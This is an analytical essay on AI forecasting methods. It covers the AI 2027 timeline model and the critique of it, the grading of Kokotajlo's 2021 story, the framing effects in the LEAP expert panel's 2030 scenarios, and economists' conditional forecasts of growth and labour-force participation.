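|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coding | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coding | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coding | November 2027 | January 2030 |

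The change of direction came in early 2026. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain that they had not expected AI systems to become able to do longer coding tasks so quickly, and that coding agents were selling very well. In August, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues thought that real AI progress had overtaken the story on one measure. The evaluator METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI itself. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) calculated that AI was therefore speeding up progress 1.7 times, a level the story reaches five months later. They all now thought that AI would probably be able to replace a company's entire research staff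 at some point in 2027, and they gave AGI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

The five-month lead is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times, and the estimate covers only one company. The August and November forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so allowing for a pause would make them later.

The update also shows how probabilities can help forecasters find their errors. In August, even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' model gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up this large by November. If METR's estimate is right, the model did badly on that question, and they have begun looking for the cause. The story can't be checked this way because it never gave the acceleration a probability.

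### The argument over the timeline model

When AI 2027 came out, its authors also published research supporting its dates. The most detailed criticism of that research came from titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) examined the code that forecast when AI would outperform human programmers.

The code used METR's *time horizon*, which measures how long a task takes a skilled person when AI succeeds at tasks of that length 80% of the time. The starting value was 15 minutes, with a first doubling after 4.5 months. In one version, to which each forecaster gave a weight of about 40%, every doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The total time for all the doublings is then

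4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

An infinite number of doublings fits into 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite by then, whether it starts at 15 minutes or a nanosecond. The assumed 10% reduction in each successive doubling time determines the date, but the authors offered little evidence for that figure and didn't allow for any uncertainty in it.

titotal then fitted two different curves to METR's eleven measurements. They matched the data about equally well, but by 2030 one had reached infinity and the other a time horizon of only a few months. titotal also found that a graph the authors had shared widely didn't come from their model, and Lifland agreed that it was not representative.

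Lifland accepted several of these corrections, which contributed to a two-year delay in his own median in July 2025. But he defends the basic idea, arguing that an AI that beats the best humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so growth must be faster than exponential at some point. He also thinks that moving from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks takes fewer new skills than moving from one minute to five. He later raised his probability of faster-than-exponential growth from 45% to 90%. He told Filan that setting the shape of the curve is very hard and may be one of the method's biggest limitations.

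Another commentary, *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, traces much of the dispute to how closely a model has to match past data, and finds titotal too strict in several places. This objection doesn't undermine titotal's point about the two curves, since both match the past but give completely different forecasts for 2030. By August 2026 the team had added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on company revenue, and all three gave similar dates. That is somewhat reassuring, but the same three people chose the inputs for each method.

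Rapid progress in 2026 doesn't settle the argument either, because a weak model can produce a roughly correct date, and most of titotal's objections were to the reasoning behind the date.

### What can accuracy mean without probabilities?

Graders first have to decide what a story's claims are, and they don't always agree. Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 that 2024 would bring nothing "substantially bigger" than the previous year's models. Spicer counted this among Kokotajlo's most impressive predictions, but Collier called it a miss because companies did train some bigger models that year. The 2021 story also mentions "Harris' election" in 2024. Kamala Harris ran that year and lost, so a generous grader could call this half right. Spicer also had an AI model grade the claims about 2022 and 2023. On a scale from 0 to 2, its scores differed from Spicer's by an average of 0.75, though it couldn't search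 the web.

Even perfect grades wouldn't measure Kokotajlo's calibration, because he didn't attach probabilities to his claims. If he had privately given each of the 35 claims a 40% chance, he would have expected 14 to come true, and 19 would mean he was too cautious. The same 19 would mean he was overconfident if he had given each an 80% chance, since he would then have expected 28. He wrote in 2021 that he expected the world to "diverge quickly" from his story, and he told Collier that reality had stayed closer to it than he expected. That suggests he was too cautious, but doesn't show by how much.

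Kokotajlo's method also makes his predictions harder to grade. He wrote each year's entry assuming the previous years had gone as he described, so his claims about 2024 are conditional forecasts. Because 2023 turned out differently, a strict grader would have to set many of them aside. Spicer and Collier treated them as ordinary predictions, which is simpler but somewhat unfair to him.

Kokotajlo proposed a different test, which was that anyone who held the errors against him should produce their own story from 2021 that was equally detailed and more accurate. This standard is sensible because every detailed story contains mistakes, but it only works if other people write stories. AI 2027 planned to give out thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternatives, and Lifland was disappointed by how few good ones appeared.

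Kokotajlo told Collier that stories complement probabilities, because writing out a possibility can show that it is more or less plausible than it seemed. A simple improvement would be for authors to keep the story but also pick twenty or thirty claims before publication, word them precisely and give each a probability. Graders would then know what the authors had believed.

### The stories that nobody graded

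People still discuss Kokotajlo's 2021 story largely because it held up well. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the story could pass for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. But other people wrote vignettes too. If twenty people each had an independent 10% chance of writing a story that looked remarkably accurate four years later, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Nobody appears to have graded the other vignettes in the same way, so we can't tell how unusual Kokotajlo's result was.

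Luck probably doesn't explain all of his success, because he was right about several different things, including revenue, the size of training runs and the move towards longer reasoning. Still, AI 2027 is a fairer test, because it became famous before anyone could check its predictions. The same is true of *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong and four as undecided.

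Forecasters can avoid selection bias by grading everything they publish. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, does this with its short lists of predictions for the coming year. Of its 69 predictions, 33 (48%) were fully right, compared with 54% for Kokotajlo's 2021 story. This comparison is weak evidence about the format, because Kokotajlo was predicting up to three years ahead and different people chose and graded the claims. To test the format, researchers could randomly assign AI experts either to write a scenario and then give probabilities for a list of events, or to give the probabilities straight away. No such experiment appears to have been published.

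## Does a fixed set of scenarios steer what experts say?

A fixed set of scenarios probably steers what experts say, because people tend to give every option on a list a share of the probability. Nobody appears to have measured the size of this effect among AI experts. In the most instructive case, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts in 2025 about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Critics disputed both the choice of scenarios and the meaning of the answers, and the institute corrected its report.

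### Three versions of 2030

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) answers a new set of questions about AI every month. The institute launched it in June 2025 and plans to run it for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys. The panel had 339 experts: 119 who worked on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The institute also questioned superforecasters and members of the public. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and explained their forecasts in writing.

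The first survey described three ways the world might look at the end of 2030. The table shortens the descriptions.

| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | AI reviews the literature well but rarely solves hard problems | Automated labs with human assistants improve existing inventions quickly | AI does years of research in days, weeks or months |
| Software | AI can do about half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person eight hours | AI can do almost all freelance jobs of up to five days | No human freelancer does better than AI |
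| Novels | A person has to rewrite them heavily | Publishable after ordinary editing | Good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Housework | In some homes, robots make coffee and load the dishwasher, slowly and with occasional human help | Robots do this in any US home, unaided and as fast as most people | Robots do it anywhere in the world, and fix the plumbing too |
| Cars | No car can drive itself everywhere | Robotaxis go wherever a human driver can | Robotaxis are 99.9% safer than human drivers |

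The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anybody uses it. An ability counts only if the AI is roughly as reliable as a professional and costs no more to run than the professional would for the same amount of time.

The experts then estimated "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. On average they said 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress, which leaves 49% for moderate. The institute plans to settle the question in December 2030 by asking the panel, or a similar one, which scenario fits best.

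### How the list of options changes the answer

In 2003 the psychologists Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich asked people about the weather in the coming week. Some gave the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day, which suggests just two possibilities, that it will be or it won't. Others gave the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which brings all seven days to mind. Both questions describe the same event, but people gave higher probabilities when asked the first. Fox and Rottenstreich concluded that people start by splitting the probability equally among the possibilities they have in mind, which gives Sunday one half or one seventh, and then adjust too little for what they know.

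Psychologists call this *partition dependence*, because the answer depends on how the question divides up the possibilities. Fox and Robert Clemen found in 2005 that it also occurs when researchers supply the categories. People's probabilities moved towards an equal share for each category, however the researchers had divided the possibilities. The bias was smaller among people who knew the subject better, but it affected even leading experts in decision analysis, who help others put probabilities on events.

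A 2006 experiment shows that partition dependence can make people less accurate. Kelly See, Fox and Rottenstreich showed people a series of coloured shapes, some more often than others, and then asked how likely each colour or shape was. The estimates fell between the frequencies people had seen and an equal split. Having money at stake doesn't reliably prevent this bias. In 2013 Fox and three colleagues reported the same pattern in the prices of experimental betting markets on basketball and football.

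None of these experiments involved AI experts, but a simple model shows what the effect could do to LEAP's question. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress 10%, moderate progress 50%, slow progress 25% and almost no progress 15%. When she fills in the survey, her answers are a mixture of her beliefs, with a weight of 70%, and an equal split among the options, with a weight of 30%. (The 30% is invented.) With LEAP's three options, she would answer

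0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 33.3% = 17%

for rapid progress. The table compares this with two other lists.

| Options on the list | Almost no progress | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What she believes | 15% | 25% | 50% | 10% |
| LEAP's three | Included in "slow" | 38% | 45% | 17% |
| The same three plus "almost no progress" | 18% | 25% | 42.5% | 14.5% |
| LEAP's three, with "rapid" divided into two scenarios | Included in "slow" | 35.5% | 42.5% | 22% for the two together |

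Her beliefs are the same in every row, but her answer for rapid progress ranges from 14.5% to 22%. LEAP's list has no option for stagnation, which raises her answer by 2.5 percentage points in this example. Omitting that option could raise an answer by at most about eight points in this model, because someone who ignored her own beliefs would say 33% with three options and 25% with four. The missing option alone therefore can't account for most of the 23% that LEAP's experts gave. Partition dependence as a whole could account for more, since an expert who gave rapid progress no chance but put a weight of about 70% on the equal split would also answer 23%.

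The averages are far from an equal split, since moderate progress got nearly half. This could reflect the experts' real view or the appeal of the middle option, which the survey described as a "middle-of-the-road future".

Another LEAP question with a fixed list is more directly about transformative AI. It uses levels 5 to 10 of the *technological Richter scale*, which the writer and forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank inventions by their effect on society. These levels range from a leading brand of windscreen wipers to an event on the scale of the rise of humans. Level 9 includes the industrial revolution, so an AI at level 9 or 10 would be transformative.

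When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about this scale in spring 2026, experts on average gave AI a 24% chance of reaching level 9 by 2040 and an 11% chance of reaching level 10, or 35% in total. Splitting the probability equally among the six levels would give those two 33%. The similarity is probably a coincidence, because the experts gave the three lowest levels only 30%, well below the 50% from an equal split. The choice of levels could still affect the forecasts. If the survey had merged the two lowest levels, an equal split would have given the top two 40%.

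### Is the slow scenario slow?

In November 2025, Bouchard objected to the content of the scenarios rather than their number, arguing that the slow scenario already described something close to artificial general intelligence. If the lowest option includes household robots, experts may take that much progress for granted and judge everything else from there. This would be a form of anchoring, with a description as the anchor instead of a number such as a listing price. Bouchard would have had progress more or less stop until 2031 in the lowest scenario.

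Connacher Murphy defended the question, as did Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute. Both pointed out that the experts only had to say which scenario panelists would choose as the *best match*. Anyone who expects AI to stall can treat "slow" as the closest of the three. The instructions also warned that reasonable people might draw the lines between slow, moderate and rapid progress differently.

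The three options cover every possible future, but their wording doesn't prevent anchoring. It also makes the results harder to interpret, because "slow" includes both a world with dishwashing robots and one in which AI hardly improves. Murphy and colleagues themselves first summarised the slow scenario as a plateau close to current levels, while Bouchard read the same text as describing near-general intelligence. Murphy added that some people thought the slow scenario had already been achieved.

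Bouchard suspects that readers fill the gaps in such descriptions differently. One may think the AI in the scenario can do only the few things listed, while another may take them as examples of thousands of other things it can do. Two experts could then give the same answer while imagining very different AIs.

Tereick also argued that if the experts had found the slow scenario extremely ambitious, they would not have answered 28% for slow and 23% for rapid. But someone who finds the slow scenario too ambitious should choose it *more* often, since it is the closest option to stagnation. A modest 28% could mean that few experts expected stagnation, or that the descriptions had raised their expectations. Tereick's better argument is that several LEAP questions left plenty of room for pessimistic answers, so a large anchoring effect should have made the scenario answers look inconsistent with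 the rest. Bouchard replied that the questions are hard to compare one to one.

Murphy's remaining defence was that more scenarios make a survey longer, and tired respondents give worse answers. The team had tested versions with a section on what AI could already do, but dropped it. Length is a good reason to leave out a whole section but a weaker one for leaving out a fourth option, because the three descriptions already run to roughly 800 words and "little improvement on 2025" would add one line.

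### What already exists in late 2026

Comparing the slow scenario with the state of AI in late 2026 can show whether the scenario was too ambitious, but not whether it influenced experts' answers in 2025.

In software, AI has probably passed the slow scenario, which requires it to do about half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In May 2026 METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model and found that it succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person 3 hours and 6 minutes. The measure closest to the scenario's is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which is considerably longer. By late 2026, leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The match isn't exact, because METR's tasks are tidier than freelance work, where clients change their minds and leave things out.

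Progress has been faster than the experts expected. In the same spring survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that AI would succeed 80% of the time on eight-hour software tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4-hour tasks, and Mythos came close to that before the survey closed.

Household robots are harder to judge. Bouchard cited the forecasting website Metaculus, whose users didn't expect a reliable, general household robot until mid-2032. The slow scenario requires less, because its robot can be slow, need help from people and work only in tidy, predictable homes. The robot maker Figure released a video of its humanoid loading a dishwasher in September 2025. A month later, its competitor 1X began taking orders for a household robot that people can steer remotely through unfamiliar chores. This sounds much like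 the slow scenario, but a company's video doesn't show how often the robot fails or what it can do in a customer's kitchen. The scenario is also slightly inconsistent, because the general rule about professional reliability doesn't fit a robot that needs occasional guidance.

The slow scenario sets upper limits on AI's abilities as well as minimum standards. In it, AI rarely solves difficult problems, and scientific breakthroughs still come almost entirely from human-run laboratories. AI has already passed these limits in mathematics. In May 2026, for example, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

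On these facts, the slow scenario was not too ambitious about software or mathematics, and Bouchard may still be right about robots. The panelists of 2030 will have to decide how much each area counts, as there is no rule for this in the question. Karger and colleagues recognised the problem in their survey of economists, which used the same scenarios. They had respondents divide 100 points among research, problem-solving, creativity, independent action and robotics, according to which would matter most for the economy.

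The wording also matters for other forecasts, because the Forecasting Research Institute has started using the slow and rapid scenarios as assumptions. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI-related global catastrophe by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. A catastrophe means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The 2% covers a much wider range of futures if experts took "slow" to include stagnation than if they pictured only the world in the description, which includes robots. If they pictured only that world, nobody has forecast the risk in one where AI stalls.

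### Three questions that sound alike

The original version of the LEAP report presented the 23% as the average expert's probability of rapid progress. But the survey had asked what share of panelists would *choose* "rapid". At least three questions are easy to confuse here:

1. How likely is rapid progress by the end of 2030?
2. How likely is it that most panelists will say "rapid"?
3. What share of panelists will say "rapid"?

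Bouchard noticed the mix-up and explained it with an example in which experts in Iceland are asked what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that Eyjafjallajökull has erupted since 2025. The true figure will be close to 0% or 100%, because an eruption is hard to miss. An expert who thinks the probability of an eruption is only 51% might therefore answer "100%". titotal, who had earlier criticised the AI 2027 timeline model, worked through the mathematics and helped convince the institute.

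An expert might give rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of panelists to say "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to say "rapid" if it doesn't, because people will disagree about what they are seeing. Her answer to the first question is 23%, and so is her answer to the second, since "rapid" gets a majority only if progress really is rapid.

The third question has no single correct answer. The average share, weighted by how likely each future is, is

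0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 20.7% + 15.4% ≈ 36%.

But the *median* share is 20%, because she thinks there is a 77% chance that the share will be exactly that. To get the best score, she should report 36% if the institute penalises the squared error and 20% if it penalises the absolute error. LEAP used squared errors, so a participant with these beliefs who wanted the best score should have written 36%, which is more than 1.5 times her probability of rapid progress.

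The formula also works backwards. Suppose another expert has the same expectations about the panel and reports an average share of 23%. If p is her probability of rapid progress, then

20% + p × (90% − 20%) = 23%,

which makes p about 4%. If she thought that only 10% of panelists would say "rapid" by mistake, p would be about 16%. The same answer can therefore come from very different beliefs about AI.

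If everyone is sure to recognise what happened, the average share equals the probability. An expert who gives the volcano a 51% chance of erupting should then report 51% under squared errors, even though the actual share will be close to 0% or 100%. Outcomes in artificial intelligence are much less clear-cut than an eruption, as shown by the disagreement over whether the slow scenario had already come true in 2025.

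Few people would do this arithmetic in the middle of a survey. Many probably gave their own probability of rapid progress, which is the most natural way to read the question after several hundred words about the three futures. One participating superforecaster later said they had done this. If everybody did, the original summary was roughly right by accident. But there is reason to be cautious about assuming so, because Murphy and colleagues left out another question from the same survey project, about AI tutoring in schools, after many respondents misunderstood it.

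By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will say that the state of AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. Murphy had already agreed to restore the words "best matching", which the first version omitted when presenting the results. The description is now accurate, but the correction can't show which question each expert had in mind.

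### Why ask about the panel at all?

The institute asked about the panel so that it could score the answers. Nobody will be able to look up in 2030 whether progress was "moderate", and experts may still disagree about it, but the institute can count how many panelists choose each scenario. The question is therefore a metaprediction, a forecast of what a panel will later say. Scoring the answers lets the institute reward accurate ones and find out which groups forecast best.

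Karger gave another reason in a discussion with titotal, using the example of a stubborn panelist, Bob, who will say "rapid" whatever happens. Asking Bob for his own view would yield nothing useful, but he may still be able to predict what his colleagues will say, and the institute can check that prediction.

titotal's reply was that a metaprediction mixes two beliefs. A person who says that half of the panel will choose "rapid" may think that rapid progress is about as likely as not and that the panel will recognise it. Another may think it very unlikely but have no faith in the panel's judgement. The panel's membership could also change by 2030. The institute has promised to recruit a similar group if necessary, with 40% computer scientists, 35% policy experts, 15% people from industry and 10% economists.

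titotal proposed asking both kinds of question. Experts would first give their own probability of each scenario, which nobody would score, and then forecast the panel's choice. This seems the best solution, because it shows what experts believe while keeping their forecasts accountable, and the second question is short once people have read the scenarios. LEAP already accepts unscored answers elsewhere. It asks directly for the chance of each level on the technological Richter scale, and in the first survey it offered ten prizes of $200 for the best explanations.

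If the institute wants only one question, the second of the three is better than the third. The second asks for a probability, and small disagreements on the panel don't affect the answer as long as the majority is clear. The institute used this form for its spring 2026 question about artificial general intelligence.

### The same scenarios, put to economists

Karger and colleagues also used a form of the second question in their survey of economists, which ran from October 2025 through February 2026. They asked how likely it was that each scenario would be a panel of experts' most common choice at the end of 2030. They reminded respondents that they might be unsure about both AI and how experts would judge it. Respondents also saw the averages from LEAP's first survey, which in a preliminary count were 29.8% for slow progress, 47.9% for moderate and 22.3% for rapid.

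LEAP ran a shortened version of the economists' survey between 9 February and 2 March 2026. The table gives the median answers for rapid progress.

| Group | Economists' survey | LEAP, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 10% | 20% |
| AI experts from industry and policy | 15% | 23% |
| Superforecasters | 10% | 15% |
| General public | 19% | 20% |

The gap in the first row probably isn't an effect of wording. LEAP's 20% comes from the shortened version of the economists' survey, not from the confusing question that Bouchard and titotal criticised. The two surveys probably used much the same wording, yet economists' answers were 20% in one and 10% in the other.

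The sample may explain part of the difference. LEAP recruited economists who work on AI. Karger and colleagues also invited specialists in growth and technology, and well-known economists such as Nobel laureates, many of whom may follow AI less closely. LEAP's economists had also been answering questions about AI for months, which could have changed their views or led sceptics to drop out. Both groups were small, with 69 economists in one survey and 54 in the other. The middle half of the answers ran from about 7% to 20% in the first and from 10% to 30% in the second, so the answers overlapped a good deal.

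Timing may explain some of the rest. An economist who answered in October 2025 knew less about the new coding agents than one who answered the following February. Those agents also changed the AI 2027 team's forecasts.

The comparison also doesn't show how the displayed averages affected the economists' answers, because everyone in their survey saw the averages and there is no group to compare them with. The median economist said 10% after seeing that an earlier panel had averaged 22.3%, so most did not go all the way up to that number. Without seeing it, they might have said 5%, or still 10%.

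Random assignment within a single LEAP survey would remove the differences in sample and timing. A third of the panel could get the original question, a third could give their own probability for the same three scenarios, and a third could do so with a stagnation option added. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of asking about the panel rather than for respondents' own probabilities, and comparing the last two would show the effect of the missing option. Murphy promised framing tests, but no results appear to have come out yet.

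## Does giving every expert the same scenario reduce disagreement?

Giving every expert the same scenario can increase disagreement. Economists' forecasts were a little closer together when they assumed slow AI progress than when they assumed no particular scenario, but much further apart when they assumed rapid progress.

Researchers use conditional forecasts partly to remove one source of disagreement. Two experts may disagree about the economy of 2050 because one expects much better AI than the other, or because they expect the same AI to have different effects. If both assume the same scenario, only the second kind of disagreement should remain. Karger and colleagues designed their survey to separate the two kinds.

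### Growth and work in three scenarios

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 economists and AI experts, and about 3% completed the survey. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 people who worked at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters, and 401 members of the public. The economists who took part were less experienced and more often European than those invited, so the team weighted their answers to correct for this.

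Respondents forecast US economic growth and the labour-force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. The rate was 62.6% at the beginning of 2025. The table gives the economists' median forecasts, with growth shown as the yearly average for 2025–2029 and 2045–2049. For two of the four rows, respondents also gave a low and a high value, with a 10% chance that the true figure would be below the low value and a 10% chance that it would be above the high one. The brackets show the median low and high values.

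| Assumed AI progress to 2030 | Growth, late 2020s | Growth, late 2040s | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assumption | 2.5% (1.0 to 4.0) | 2.5% (0.4 to 5.0) | 61.0% (57.3 to 65.0) | 58.3% (50.0 to 65.0) |
| Slow | 2.0% | 2.0% | 61.5% | 59.2% |
| Moderate | 2.6% | 2.8% | 60.7% | 57.0% |
| Rapid | 3.3% (1.2 to 5.5) | 3.5% (1.0 to 7.0) | 59.3% (54.7 to 62.3) | 55.0% (45.5 to 61.0) |

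Assuming rapid AI progress raises forecast growth by about one percentage point a year. The US economy would then be about 25% larger in 2050 than in the forecast that assumes no particular scenario. Labor force participation would fall to a level last seen before most women had paid jobs. The forecast growth is still far below the 30% a year that some writers on AI consider possible. The AI experts' median forecast for the late 2040s under rapid progress was 5.3% a year, which was higher than the economists' median.

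Economists gave several reasons for expecting only small gains from such capable machines. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Power plants and data centres take years to build, and an ageing population and trade wars could cancel out some of the gains.

### Agreement about slow progress, disagreement about rapid progress

The next table shows how far the experts' central forecasts differed. Each range covers the middle half of the group.

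| Assumed AI progress to 2030 | Economists: growth, late 2020s | AI experts: growth, late 2040s | Economists: participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assumption | 2.0 to 3.0% | 2.1 to 5.5% | 55.2 to 60.5% |
| Slow | 1.5 to 2.2% | 1.9 to 4.3% | 57.1 to 60.6% |
| Moderate | 2.2 to 3.0% | 2.7 to 6.0% | 55.0 to 60.4% |
| Rapid | 2.9 to 4.5% | 3.1 to 10.0% | 50.0 to 60.0% |

For participation in 2050, the economists' range is 3.5 points wide under slow progress, 5.3 points with no assumption about progress and 10 points under rapid progress. The superforecasters' range grows more, from 7 points with no assumption to 24 under rapid progress.

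Unconditional forecasts hide this disagreement because most experts think rapid progress is unlikely. Suppose two economists both give it a 14% chance and expect 2.3% growth otherwise. If it happens, one expects 3% growth and the other 10%. Their unconditional forecasts are

0.14 × 3% + 0.86 × 2.3% ≈ 2.4%

0.14 × 10% + 0.86 × 2.3% ≈ 3.4%,

so a disagreement of seven points shrinks to one. Asking about the scenario directly brings it back into view.

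People can also be unsure without disagreeing, and their uncertainty doesn't always rise with their disagreement. For participation in 2030, the typical economist's own range was nearly 8 points wide both without an assumption and under rapid progress. But when Karger and colleagues pooled all the economists' probabilities, the range grew from about 8 points without an assumption to about 11 under rapid progress. Assuming rapid progress therefore increased disagreement among the economists without making the typical economist less sure.

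### Answers that contradict each other

To be consistent, a person's forecast without an assumed scenario must lie between their lowest and highest scenario forecasts. If an expert or superforecaster broke this rule and didn't resolve the contradiction when invited to, Karger and colleagues excluded that person's forecasts for that outcome and year. They excluded the growth forecasts of 3 of the 69 economists for 2030 and 5 for 2050, and the participation forecasts of 6 for 2030 and 9 for 2050. They didn't contact members of the public about contradictions, and they excluded a much larger share of the public's answers, including 26% for growth in 2030 and 36% for participation in 2050.

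The corrections left the economists' growth forecasts without an assumption at 2.5% and lowered their forecast for the late 2020s under rapid progress from 3.5% to 3.3%. The superforecasters' growth forecast for the late 2040s under rapid progress fell from 4.5% to 4.0%, one of the larger changes. Weighting the economists mattered more than the corrections did. It lowered their forecast of participation in 2050 under rapid progress from 58% to 55%, and some economists counted up to 13 times as much as others.

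Two of the other checks are open to criticism. One compared each person's forecast that assumed no scenario to the weighted average of their three scenario forecasts, but flagged an answer only if the difference was more than five times the first forecast. Someone who forecast 2.5% growth would have passed unless the scenarios implied growth above 15% or below −10%. Another check flagged people who thought AI would push an outcome in the opposite direction from more than 85% of respondents. Holding a minority view isn't a contradiction, and asking these people to reconsider may have moved some of them towards the majority, which is a drawback in a study of disagreement. The team did tell them they could keep their answers.

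### Splitting the spread into four parts

To find out why forecasts differ, Karger and colleagues split their *variance*, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Imagine picking a forecaster at random, then a scenario according to that forecaster's probabilities, then a growth rate from the forecaster's range for that scenario. Let I be the forecaster, R the scenario and Y the growth rate. The variance of Y is then

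Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | R, I)] + E[Var(E[Y | R, I] | R)] + Var(E[Y | R]),

where E means "the average of" and the bar means "given". The first term measures how unsure each person is about growth within a scenario. The second measures how much people's average forecasts differ within the same scenario. The third measures how far apart the scenarios are. It splits again into

Var(E[Y | R]) = E[Var(E[Y | R] | I)] + Var(E[E[Y | R] | I]),

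which separates each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen from disagreement between people about how likely the scenarios are.

The team illustrates the method with two invented forecasters, using only two scenarios: rapid progress, and slow or moderate progress combined.

| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 40% | 8.0%, give or take 0.9 | 2.0%, give or take 0.6 |
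| Forecaster B | 10% | 6.0%, give or take 0.9 | 2.4%, give or take 0.6 |

The "give or take" figures are standard deviations, the square roots of variances. On average, the two give rapid progress a 25% chance. A gives it four times the probability that B does, so A's forecast gets four times the weight in the average for that scenario:

- average growth if rapid: 0.8 × 8.0 + 0.2 × 6.0 = 7.6%
- average growth otherwise: 0.4 × 2.0 + 0.6 × 2.4 = 2.24%

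The gap between the scenarios is 5.36 points, so the variance between them is 0.25 × 0.75 × 5.36² ≈ 5.39. Within the scenarios, the forecasters' own uncertainty adds 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6² ≈ 0.47, and their disagreement adds about 0.19. The total variance is 6.05, and 89% of it lies between the scenarios.

The economists' real answers look completely different.

| Share of the variance | A and B | Growth, late 2020s | Growth, late 2040s | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
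|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty within a scenario | 7.8% | 78.7% | 75.3% | 85.2% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement within a scenario | 3.1% | 16.1% | 19.4% | 11.6% | 39.7% |
| Own uncertainty about which scenario happens | 78% | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 11% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Differences between the AI scenarios account for only about 5% of the variance in the economists' forecasts of growth in the late 2020s. Most of the rest comes from each economist's own uncertainty. Telling an economist how fast AI will progress up to 2030 would therefore remove little of her uncertainty about growth.

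The method can't use everyone's answers. The team asked for ranges only under rapid progress and with no scenario assumed, so it had to calculate each person's uncertainty under the combined slow and moderate scenario from those two. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 30% chance, and their standard deviation for growth is 2 points under rapid progress but only 1 point overall. Rapid progress alone would contribute 0.3 × 2² = 1.2 to the variance, more than the total variance of 1. The team removed such cases. Their share for economists is 11% to 21% in the paper's main text but 6% to 16% in its appendix.

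### Do experts disagree about AI or about economics?

Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree mainly about the economic effects of AI, and much less about how fast AI will progress. They base this on comparing the second and fourth rows of the table, where the figures for growth in the late 2020s are 16.1% and 0.3%.

Economists disagree about AI progress despite the 0.3% figure. The middle half of them gave slow progress a probability of anywhere from 17% to 60%. Disagreement about the probability of rapid progress affects the growth forecasts only if growth would be very different under rapid progress. For these economists, the gap between the scenarios is about one percentage point, compared with more than five for A and B. If the economists' gap were about seven points and nothing else changed, the two kinds of disagreement would contribute equally. The finding therefore holds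 for people who expect rapid AI progress to have modest effects on growth. A group that expected explosive growth could produce the opposite result with the same disagreement about AI.

Combining slow and moderate progress could also mislead, since two economists who disagree about which is more likely will seem to disagree about economics. This hardly matters for growth, because moving 43 percentage points of probability (the width of that middle half) from slow to moderate progress raises expected growth by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

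A second sample supports the team's conclusion. LEAP's economists thought rapid progress was twice as likely as the main study's economists did, yet both groups forecast 2.5% growth for the late 2020s. For the late 2040s, however, LEAP's economists forecast growth half a percentage point higher.

Tom Cunningham takes the opposing view. The team quotes him as writing, "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." His *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists fourteen published estimates of how much AI will add to yearly growth, ranging from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) finds nearly the same range and traces it to three assumptions.

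Many of these estimates come from models, which calculate an outcome from assumptions, rather than from people's forecasts. The economist Daron Acemoglu produced the lowest estimate. He assumed that AI could help with 20% of tasks in the US economy and that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. With labour savings of 27% on each, productivity in his model rises by at most 0.71% over the decade. Near the high end, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh assumed that machines take over all work within twenty years, and growth in their model reaches about 18% a year.

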